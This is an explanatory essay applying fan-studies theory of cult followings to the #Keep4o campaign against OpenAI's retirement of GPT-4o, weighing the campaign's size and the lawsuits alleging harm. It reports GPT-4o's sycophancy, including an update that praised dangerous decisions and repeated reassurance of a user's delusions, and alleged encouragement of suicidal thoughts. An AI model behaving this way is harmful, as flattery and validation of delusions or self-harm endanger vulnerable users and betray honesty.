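# Why some AI models attract devoted fans who resist safety criticism

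## What is a cult following, and what would it predict about AI models?

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from its chatbot app, ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking live on the technology podcast TBPN when co-host Jordi Hays told him that "thousands of messages" about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the messages to a small group of users who were begging Altman to keep the model.

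Their campaign, #Keep4o, began in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to replace GPT-4o. They wanted the old model even though OpenAI offered newer ones and families had begun to sue the company, some alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Why would people campaign for the model anyway, and why do some of them reject the claim that it is unsafe?

The idea of a cult following may help explain why some AI models attract devoted fans. Scholars of film and television audiences use the term for a small, intensely devoted audience that sets itself apart from mainstream taste. They don't mean it as an insult or a diagnosis, and it is unrelated to religious cults. Applied to AI, the term would cover devoted users, meaning people who publicly defend or campaign for a particular model or service. The idea would have to explain how these users respond to safety criticism,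 meaning claims, whether or not well supported, that a model harms people or fails to protect them.

### Models, weights, retirement and sycophancy

A model is one trained version of an AI system. ChatGPT is the app, and GPT-4o was one of several models that could write its replies. OpenAI can change the model without changing how the app looks, so users notice the change mainly in the style of the answers. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one student told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The remark appears at the start of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of 1,482 #Keep4o posts on the social network X.

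A model's weights are numbers set during training, which a computer combines with a user's message to calculate a reply piece by piece. Running the model requires the weights and enough computing power, so saved conversations are not enough. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, and in October 2026 a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba asked the company to publish them. In 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the campaign, BlueBeba compares the weights to a finished dish and says the campaigners can do without the recipe, meaning the training data and methods.

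A company retires a model by withdrawing it from some or all users, without necessarily deleting it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT two weeks later. The company said it was doing so because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers kept their access through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. OpenAI has since set 23 October 2026 as the end date for the oldest version of GPT-4o in the API, 量子位 reported.

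Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when doing so is untruthful or bad for them. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it praise nearly everything users told it, including plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it. Users' liking for a model is therefore weak evidence that it is good for them, though it is not evidence that the model is bad for them either. Many people who valued GPT-4o's warmth also complained about the April update.

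### How scholars define a cult following

The American critic Danny Peary popularized the idea of cult films in *Cult Movies* (1981), a collection of essays on 100 films. He describes them as films that part of the audience has "cherished, protected, and most of all, enthusiastically championed". Ordinary Hollywood films never reach that status, because everyone sees them in much the same way and nobody needs to defend them. People argue about a cult film's quality, and its admirers believe they have found something in it that critics and average viewers missed. Peary's list includes *The Wizard of Oz* and *Casablanca* as well as *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, a science fiction film that many people watch for its ineptitude. Evidently, something can start out popular and still acquire a cult following, which matters for GPT-4o because it was ChatGPT's standard model until August 2025.

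Umberto Eco, the Italian novelist and theorist of signs, argued in an essay on *Casablanca* that a work needs more than fans' love to become a cult object. It must also supply a "completely furnished world" (quoted on the website Jahsonic), so that fans can quote its characters and episodes as if they were part of the fans' own private world. Fans must also be able to take the work to pieces, which is easier with a ramshackle film that they remember as separate scenes and lines than with a seamless one that they remember as a whole. In Eco's theory, then, flaws help a work gain a cult following. His examples in *The Cult of the Imperfect* (2019) include *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a formally bloated novel, and to a lesser extent *Hamlet*.

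Matt Hills, a British scholar of fandom, starts with the fan instead. Busse and Gray (2011), in *Fan Cultures and Fan Communities*, explain that Hills borrows an idea from the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who wrote about the blanket or toy that a small child clings to for security. A film or series can play a similar role for an adult, and a fan culture forms among people for whom the same one has played that role. Cornel Sandvoss, another theorist in this line, compares the object of fandom to a mirror. Sports fans who think of themselves as nationalists see a nationalist team, while fans of the same team who value diversity see a multicultural one. Both accounts tie devotion to self-definition, but Hills adds the condition that the object "continues to exist" as part of the fan's cultural experience, which film fans can usually count on and users of a commercial AI model cannot.

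In *Cult fictions*, Mark Jancovich (2002) looked at the other half of the definition, the mainstream from which fans set themselves apart. He criticised the film scholar Jeffrey Sconce for failing to question what fans believe about their own difference. In Jancovich's view, "the mainstream" is a vague and contradictory category that fans construct to have something to oppose. Cult film fandom grew out of the market and the universities, through the programming of particular cinemas and the intellectual fashions of the time, rather than as a revolt against them.

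Jancovich drew here on Sarah Thornton, who studied British dance clubs and raves in the 1990s. She coined the term "subcultural capital" for the standing that people gain within a scene by knowing, owning or liking the right things. This standing is worth less when everybody has plenty of it. Thornton found that hostile tabloid coverage gave a club scene credibility, while friendly coverage in the same papers could ruin it.

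### Does the cult lie in the work or in its audience?

These scholars disagree, and their disagreements affect what to look for in AI. Eco attributes a cult largely to the work itself. The critic Jonathan Rosenbaum, reviewing a collection of essays on cult film, noted that definitions vary widely. He also noted that two of the contributors, J. P. Telotte and Larry Vonalt, dispute Eco's account of *Casablanca* because they find the film more coherent than Eco did. If they are right, a film can have a cult without being ramshackle. A Times Higher Education reviewer of another anthology, *The Cult Film Reader*, went further and suggested that almost any film can qualify, since some are cultish from the start and others become so later. Hills takes a middle position, arguing that work and audience shape each other and neither comes first.

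If Eco is right, features of GPT-4o itself, such as its tone, habits and perhaps its excesses, should explain #Keep4o, and models without those features should be retired with little protest. If the audience creates the cult following instead, nearly any model could acquire one, provided that enough users have built something around it and an event brings them together.

Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can make a cult on purpose. Eco held that works speak to one another "independently of the intentions of their authors", a line that the National Gallery of Art quotes in its notes on *Casablanca*, and the film scholar Ernest Mathijs has stressed how accidental cult followings are. Busse and Gray observe that the entertainment industry still tries to create them through official forums and fan competitions, where it tends to curb the odder things fans make. They insist that fans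 whom a company has gathered differ from a community with its own history. AI companies complicate this distinction because they adjust their models in response to what users like. Some of GPT-4o's appeal that seems accidental may be the result of those adjustments.

Definitions of fandom differ on whether a fan needs other fans. Sandvoss defines fandom as regular, emotionally involved consumption, which a person can do alone. Busse and Gray treat emotional investment and involvement with other fans as separate scales, and reserve "fandom" for people who score on both. Their distinction suits AI well, because someone who talks to GPT-4o every night and tells nobody is heavily invested but belongs to no following. Busse and Gray also warn that vocal fans make "a dangerously ideal research subject", since they explain themselves readily and obscure the quieter audience. That warning applies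 to inferences from #Keep4o, since Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts.

### What a cult following is not

A religious cult, in the everyday sense, claims authority over how its members live. Members of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple gave it their property and followed him from California to Guyana in the 1970s. The definition of a cult following doesn't require a leader, a doctrine or obedience. In *Sacralising Fandom?*, Hills objects even to the milder claim that fandom is a kind of religion. Writers who make that claim usually assume that modern people have lost their faith and use fandom to fill the gap. Hills calls this the "loss hypothesis" and points out that its supporters seldom study actual fans. Fandom also differs from religion in that fans of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* happily rewrite the official story, whereas believers rarely rewrite scripture.

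Similar reasoning about loss appears in discussions of chatbots. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that a chatbot could fill the gap for people who have nobody to accept them. That may well be true of some users, but Hills's objection applies here too, because only evidence about the users can establish how many.

A brand community is a group of consumers united by admiration for one brand, such as the Harley Owners Group, which Harley-Davidson founded in 1983. Its members can be as devoted as any film fan, but they need not feel that the public has misjudged their motorcycles, and they can look forward to the next one. #Keep4o fits this description poorly. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust". These users admired one product and had fallen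 out with the company that made it, whereas admirers of the OpenAI brand itself could move to GPT-5.2.

Ordinary customer loyalty involves less than a cult following. A shopper buys the same coffee every week because it is reliable, and would be annoyed if the shop stopped selling it. Some of the #Keep4o protest is of this kind. One creative professional in Lai's study had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow to that business. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence, about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to decline, which he called exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining). Customers who have put months of work into a tool find it hard to leave, so they complain loudly, and their protest can be explained without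 a theory of cults.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a performer or character who does not know the person exists, such as a regular viewer's affection for a television newsreader. Altman conceded in an interview with Platformer in August 2025 that OpenAI had overlooked such bonds between some users and GPT-4o. The term fits only loosely here, because the software replies to its users. It also describes only the bond between one person and one figure, whereas a cult following also includes bonds among fans.

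*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) applied fan studies to the audience of Neuro-sama, an animated streamer whose words come from a language model. The fans knew how the character worked but became attached to it anyway, and they helped shape it through their jokes and donations. Yet 96% of those surveyed had first found Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations and only 17% through friends, which differs greatly from Peary's picture of a few people discovering what everyone else had missed. Neuro-sama also performs for a crowd, whereas a ChatGPT conversation normally involves only one user. GPT-4o's admirers therefore had no shared scenes to quote and had to form a community through petitions and testimonials.

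### Four predictions

If GPT-4o or any other model has a cult following in the scholars' sense, its devoted users should define themselves through it. Fans differ in how far they do this, and Busse and Gray record their joking names for the two extremes, "Fandom Is a Way of Life" and "Fandom Is Just a Goddamned Hobby". Hills quotes a study of fans of the horror film *The Wicker Man* who used their rituals as "a way of defining their essential difference". AI users would fit this pattern if they made the model part of how they describe themselves and took an attack on it as an attack on them. One #Keep4o supporter wrote on X in 2026 that the campaigners were still there every day, and that this was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. The post is mostly about the campaigners rather than the model. However, members of brand communities also define themselves through what they buy, so finding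 this pattern among AI users would not show whether they are a cult following or a brand community.

Cult fans should also admit the object's flaws and enjoy them ironically. *Reefer Madness* (1936) was made to warn young people against marijuana, but its lasting audience has been marijuana smokers, who enjoyed its errors and low-budget production. If GPT-4o had a similar following, users would joke about its flattery, parody it affectionately and like it partly because it overdoes things. This prediction separates the theories better than the one about identity, because neither a satisfied customer nor a grieving friend would have reason to enjoy the faults. Earnest grief, or denial that the faults exist, would count against a cult reading but not refute it, since film cults include both earnest and ironic fans.

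If a model has a cult following, its followers should value it more when outsiders disapprove of it and less when it becomes popular. Both predictions follow from Thornton's account of subcultural capital, and the film scholar Joanne Hollows describes the second among cult film fans, who resented home video for opening their films to a wider and supposedly passive public. The second prediction is the more demanding test, because people defend what they love against criticism for many reasons, including reactance, the urge to regain a freedom they feel they have lost. Only a theory about distinction implies that they would care less for GPT-4o if everyone liked it. Campaigners who want the model available to as many people as possible are behaving unlike Thornton's clubbers.

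Criticism of AI models also differs in kind from criticism of cult films. The claim that a model encouraged someone's delusions is factual and may be true or false, whereas calling *Plan 9 from Outer Space* a bad film is a judgement of taste. Fan studies has little practice with factual criticism. As Busse and Gray describe it, the field grew out of efforts to defend audiences whom others mocked as passive or maladjusted. It became good at explaining why fans resist critics, but whether the critics were right seldom mattered much.

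A cult following can outlive the owner's interest in the object. *Star Trek* found a larger audience in repeats after its cancellation, and one scholar whom Hills discusses thinks *Buffy* would be little more than an old television series if its fans had not kept it alive. Users began trying to do the same for GPT-4o before its retirement took effect. In the petition *Save GPT-4o*, they asked OpenAI to release what they called "the Model We Love", and some tried to train imitations on their own computers. On 28 February, two weeks after the model had gone, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. Such persistence would be hard to explain as customer loyalty once a comparable product was available. However, fans of a cult film need only a surviving print, and OpenAI holds the surviving copy of GPT-4o. If the campaign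 fades, the cause may as easily be lack of access as lack of devotion. Former campaigners settling contentedly with a newer model would be clearer evidence against a cult following.

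## Which AI models have devoted followings, and how large are they?

GPT-4o has the best-documented following of any AI model, partly because OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT twice. Judging the size of that following requires knowing the order of events, because OpenAI changed who could use the model, and how easily, several times.

### GPT-4o from release to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release on 13 May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign. Excluding the model ChatGPT launched with in 2022, no other model has been the default for as long. A supporter started the main petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, in April 2025, four months before OpenAI first removed the model.

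When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in the Reddit reactions he read. Some people missed other models, such as o3, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described users who were upset mainly because the change had disrupted their work. Only GPT-4o's admirers turned the complaint into a lasting campaign.

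OpenAI gave way within days and agreed to bring GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

The next dispute was over safety routing, the practice of passing a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would do this with some conversations. In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that other models were writing some of the replies, and they accused the company of switching models in secret. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional. The campaigners complained that the app didn't show when this was happening. In the case it later sent to OpenAI, the #Keep4o Community (2026) said the screen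 still showed "ChatGPT 4o" while another model was answering.

According to the campaigners, Altman said on a 29 October livestream that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and promised plenty of notice if that changed. In November, OpenAI told developers it would remove one version of GPT-4o from the API, but it had set no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing the change. Business and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose.

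### How long can developers still use it?

Developers have kept access to GPT-4o for longer, but not to the version that ChatGPT's users knew best. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and offered developers the version then running in ChatGPT as chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to its *Deprecations*, a list of models that the company is withdrawing. Wu points out that OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of the later ChatGPT version. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so anyone who has used GPT-4o through the API since February has been talking to an older version than the one retired from ChatGPT.

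On 14 October 2026, nine days before the original version was due to close, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down the two remaining text versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period in its list. It says there that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but this is unlikely to help people who used GPT-4o through a ChatGPT subscription.

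The campaigners asked for less as access narrowed. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community proposed a "Legacy Tier" that would charge subscribers extra for an unchanging GPT-4o with a daily usage limit. At the end of July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. On 7 October BlueBeba requested the weights as part of a proposed policy on archiving retired models. OpenAI had not answered any of these requests by 11 October, according to 量子位. The notice covering the last text versions came three days later.

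### How many people want GPT-4o back?

OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many users it was counting. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimate of 100 million daily users, which gives about 100,000 people. The campaigners assume that OpenAI counted its whole user base of about 800 million, which gives about 800,000.

The #keep4o campaigners object mainly to the percentage. In their press release, they called it "denominator inflation", because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and by then could not select GPT-4o. This is a fair point about popularity. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. But the objection doesn't change the headcount for a given total, and the campaigners' preferred total implies a larger group of users than the total reported in the press.

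The figure has other weaknesses as a measure of devotion. It probably leaves out some people who preferred GPT-4o but didn't bother to select it by hand, since ChatGPT opened with a newer model. It also leaves out those who had already left over safety routing. And it may include people who picked GPT-4o every day out of habit, or because it handled one task well, and moved on in February without complaint.

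The other available figures count people who did something in public.

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main petition, October 2026 | 23,930 | 量子位 |
| X accounts posting under #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 | Wu |
| Personal testimonies in the campaign's archive, May 2026 | over 1,300 | #Keep4o Community |
| People at the San Francisco vigil, February 2026 | over 30 | 量子位 |

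The number of signatures on the petition is a poor measure of how many people still care about GPT-4o, because signing takes a minute, people who have never used the model can do it, and signers rarely remove their names later. The growth in signatures is more informative. The petition had 21,900 signatures shortly after the model's retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, and gained only about 2,000 more over the next eight months. Most people willing to sign had evidently done so by the time the model was retired.

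Petitions for the weights attracted far fewer people. One that asked for a non-commercial research licence had 472 signatures in October. Another, written on behalf of neurodivergent users, had passed 1,234 on the day after the retirement, according to *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026). Perhaps many signers of the main petition just wanted the model back in the app they already used. Few of them could have run such a large model themselves, and some may never have heard of model weights.

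Wu's corpus gives the best view of the campaign's active members. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, an average of almost ten per account. Wu left out replies, reposts and quotations, which removes much of the repetition that makes online campaigns look larger than they are. A few accounts that posted hundreds of times each could still have raised the average. One person can also run several accounts, and critics can use a hashtag too. The corpus misses deleted posts, posts without the hashtag and everything on other platforms, including the Reddit forums where the protest was loudest in August 2025.

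The campaigners claim more than a million posts, including 300,000 in the first three weeks, but do not explain how they reached the estimate. Replies and reposts could account for much of the gap between their figure and Wu's, so the two may be compatible. Even a million posts could come from a few thousand people. The campaigners' case to OpenAI also cites an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same months, but this is evidently an earlier version of Wu's dataset and not independent evidence. The 58 million views that Wu recorded do not represent 58 million people, because one person scrolling through X can produce dozens of views in an evening.

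On these figures, a few thousand people have campaigned publicly for GPT-4o, and perhaps twenty thousand more have supported them at least once. The accounts in Wu's corpus equal about 6% of the model's daily users in its last weeks if Quiroz-Gutierrez's total is right, or less than 1% if the campaigners' total is right. Either way, far fewer people fit the scholars' definition of a cult following than used GPT-4o every day.

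### Devotion to a model, a character, an app or a company

People who say they love an AI may be devoted to a model, a character, an app or a company, and the simplest way to tell which is to ask what would satisfy them. Someone devoted to a model wants that model, whichever app or company supplies it. Someone devoted to a character would be content with another model that could play the part convincingly. Someone devoted to an app would still love it if the model changed, and someone devoted to a company would also love its next product.

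Replika is the clearest case of devotion to a character. The app, made by Luka, gives each user a companion to name and shape. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay. The companions kept their names and appearance, but many users felt that the companion they knew was gone. Users were distressed enough that moderators of the main Reddit forum posted suicide prevention information. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

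In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users in this episode perceived a break in their companion's identity, and that this perception predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. These users evidently valued something else more than access to the app. The case also shows that a company can provoke such a reaction without withdrawing a named product, by changing behaviour that users regard as part of the character's identity.

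Companion apps can also shut down. Wu cites a study by Jaime Banks of the closure of one called Soulmate AI, which some users described as a technical deletion and others as a death. Even among people who choose an app for companionship, then, not everyone is devoted to a character.

The campaign for GPT-4o is mostly about the model, rather than ChatGPT or OpenAI. OpenAI kept users' old conversations in ChatGPT and let them continue with newer models, which would have satisfied people devoted to the app. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, which included switching to another model and reaching GPT-4o by another route. The campaigners also threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse on 13 February, which people loyal to OpenAI would be unlikely to do.

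Many of them were also attached to a character. On *4o*, a Change.org page that collects signers' comments, a writer with a spinal cord injury describes "Cleo", a GPT-4o persona, as both a writing partner and "a treasured family member". Another signer calls GPT-4o a mirror and says of the subscription, "I'm here *for* 4o." The first signer values the model because it can be Cleo. That signer might stop campaigning if a newer model could play Cleo well enough, while the second might not. Some users' home-made imitations would be a good test of this, since they offer something like the character without the original model.

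None of these cases shows devotion to a company, and devotion to an app is hard to separate from other kinds of devotion. Character.AI, where people talk to many different invented characters, may be a better place to look for devotion to an app.

### GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller appeals

GPT-4.5 was a later and larger OpenAI model. OpenAI removed it from the API in July 2025, and by 2026 only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it, through a settings menu. OpenAI (2026) said in its 28 May release notes that the model would leave ChatGPT on 27 June because of limited usage. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* shows that at least one journalist thought the model had admirers. The headline doesn't establish how many there were, how they responded to the retirement, or whether they found one another, as they would need to do to become a following.

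The same release notes set 26 August as the retirement date for o3, a model built to work through difficult problems before answering. In July a user started the petition *Save ChatGPT O3*, praising the model's depth and accuracy and objecting that subscribers would have to pay extra to use it through the API. The petition has 52 signatures against a goal of 10,000. Its late start and lack of publicity may have hurt it, but they probably don't fully explain a gap as wide as that between 52 signatures and nearly 24,000.

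In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks the company to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online. Most of the argument comes from #Keep4o, including the charge of "bait-and-switch" and the complaint that companies treat attachment as an illness. The user says that many developers and heavy users want the model kept, but gives no count. Someone replied sympathetically and suggested Google's feedback form. This is evidence that GPT-4o's campaigns have given users of other models arguments against retirement, but it is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a following of its own.

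Similar appeals appear regularly on OpenAI's developer forum, where users have pleaded for GPT-4.1, for an old set of synthetic voices ("familiar voices matter") and for the weights of the video model Sora 2. In November 2026, the GPT-4.1 thread had eight replies and the voices thread had three. Some users of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet held a funeral for it in San Francisco in August 2025.

### What do the favourites have in common?

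GPT-4o probably gained devoted fans partly because people had so long to get attached to it. Wu cites research by Marita Skjuve and colleagues, who followed 25 Replika users for twelve weeks and found that their bonds generally formed gradually, through repeated conversation. GPT-4o was the default model for well over a year, which gave users time to form such bonds. Its audience was also so large that even a tiny proportion of enthusiasts would amount to thousands of people.

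Wide exposure is not enough to give a model a devoted following, though. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it became famous, was also very widely known, but it has no comparable campaign. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would remove GPT-3.5 and other old models from the API, the developers who replied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* mostly had practical objections. One was upset about losing versions that customers had spent a lot of time adapting to their needs. Others worried about faulty replacements or decided to move to another supplier.

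GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini make a closer comparison because they left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, after the same announcement or an earlier one. The campaigners demanded the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5, although it too had been ChatGPT's default for a time. Abrupt removal by an unresponsive company can't be the whole explanation if people fight it for only some models.

Users valued the manner of GPT-4o and the Replika companions as well as their answers, which sets these models apart from o3 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's users had asked OpenAI for its warmth, and in Wu's analysis their most common reason for wanting to keep it was trust or continuity in the relationship. This gives some support to Eco's view that features of the object help to produce the cult, but the support is limited because users disagree about which models have the right manner. When GPT-5.1 appeared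 in November 2025, the #keep4o movement called it colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT four months later, and one contributor to *Deprecation notice* soon asked for it back, describing it as "a proven assistant behavior" that newer models had not fully preserved.

Any list of favourites also depends on which models companies have tried to remove. Posting under #keep4o surged when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and reached its highest level around the model's final retirement. The main petition passed 20,000 signatures only after OpenAI announced that retirement in January 2026. Models still in service may have equally devoted users who have had no reason to organise. GPT-4o had been available for eleven months before anyone started a petition to keep it, so a survey of AI campaigns during those months would have missed it.

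## How strong is the evidence that these models did harm?

Whether GPT-4o's supporters are resisting evidence depends on how strong the evidence is. Doubting a poorly supported claim is reasonable, and even strong evidence may support less than critics infer from it. For example, a transcript can show that GPT-4o gave a dangerous reply without showing that the reply caused a death or that such replies were common.

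### What do the families allege, and what does OpenAI answer?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT pointed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In court papers quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

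These accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and the misuse defence is about who is responsible for the replies, not their content. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively from Adam's chats. The full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal, could settle that objection. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. But even a complete transcript can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

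On 6 November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people aged 17 to 48 who died by suicide, and three come from survivors, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the organisations. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who the lawyers say had no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He allegedly asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling the truth, and it reassured him every time. Another survivor, Jacob Irwin, needed hospital treatment for mania and psychosis. The lawyers accuse OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into a week and releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", as Fortune (2025) reported.

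One of these suits concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student who had used ChatGPT since October 2023 and died in July 2025. According to his family's lawyers, the chatbot replied like a neutral tool at first and became affectionate only after GPT-4o's release. That change is better evidence about GPT-4o than the fact that he used it, but much else could have changed over those months, including his state of mind and what he told the chatbot.

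In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the motion that led to this were wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In July, when there were about two dozen suits, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The growth doesn't show that harm became more common, because families also learn from publicised suits that they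 can sue.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. That accusation concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a state might win without proving that GPT-4o caused any particular death.

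The coordinated cases could take years. A central dispute before the judge, Ethan Schulman, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, a classification that would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law. The answer will matter to the families, but it won't establish how dangerous GPT-4o was. Nor does an April 2026 ruling in which a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue suing OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing over the deaths in state court.

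Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, a notice from a group representing plaintiffs, describes the coordinated suits as arising from GPT-4o. A more recent case suggests that the problem is wider. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias raised the subject of suicide in late March. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a newer model presumably wrote those replies. If the allegations are true, the danger was not limited to GPT-4o and continued after its retirement. Campaigners could fairly cite the case as a reason not to single out GPT-4o, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o was safe.

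### 300 reports among 900 million users

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions. Most involve GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. These cases can reveal unexpected patterns, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's grandiose theory for weeks. But they can't show that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for well over a year. Even if every chatbot carried the same risk per hour of conversation, the most widely used one would probably have the most cases.

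The Human Line Project's 300 cases don't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows what share of all cases the group hears about. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the group heard of every case, there was one case per 3 million users. If it heard of only one in 1,000, there were 300,000 cases, or one per 3,000 users. Many cases may go unreported, since people with delusions rarely recognize them and many of their relatives have probably never heard of the group.

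The number of people at risk is uncertain too. Many of the 900 million may use ChatGPT only for short practical tasks. If the danger falls mainly on people who talk to it for hours a day, and there are a million of them, the same 300 reports would amount to about one in 3,300 of those people, not counting unreported cases.

Even knowing the true number of cases would not be enough to tell how many the chatbot caused, because some people develop psychosis every year whatever software they use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 people in every 100,000 do. Among 900 million ChatGPT users, that would be 180,000 people a year even if ChatGPT did no harm, and all 300 reports could come from this group. If ChatGPT instead raised everyone's risk by a tenth, it would cause 18,000 additional cases a year, sixty times the number of reports. The 300 reports are consistent with both scenarios.

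The reports also don't show that delusion is a typical outcome of talking to GPT-4o. If even 1% of 900 million users had had such an experience, the Human Line Project would have heard of only one case in 30,000. To measure the added risk, researchers would need to record people's mental health beforehand, then follow similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used different models. Without that record, a comparison of heavy and light users could exaggerate the harm, because people who are already becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more.

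Testimony about benefit has the same weaknesses. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account deserves to be taken as seriously as a bereaved family's, but it leaves the same doubt about what would have happened without GPT-4o. The #Keep4o campaign's archive holds more than 1,300 testimonies, over four times the number of cases in the Human Line Project's collection. But the two groups appealed to different people for different purposes, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o helped four times as many people as it harmed.

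### What do OpenAI's own figures measure?

OpenAI can examine far more conversations than any outside group. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that among users active in a given week, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, these estimates equal about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some people in more than one group.

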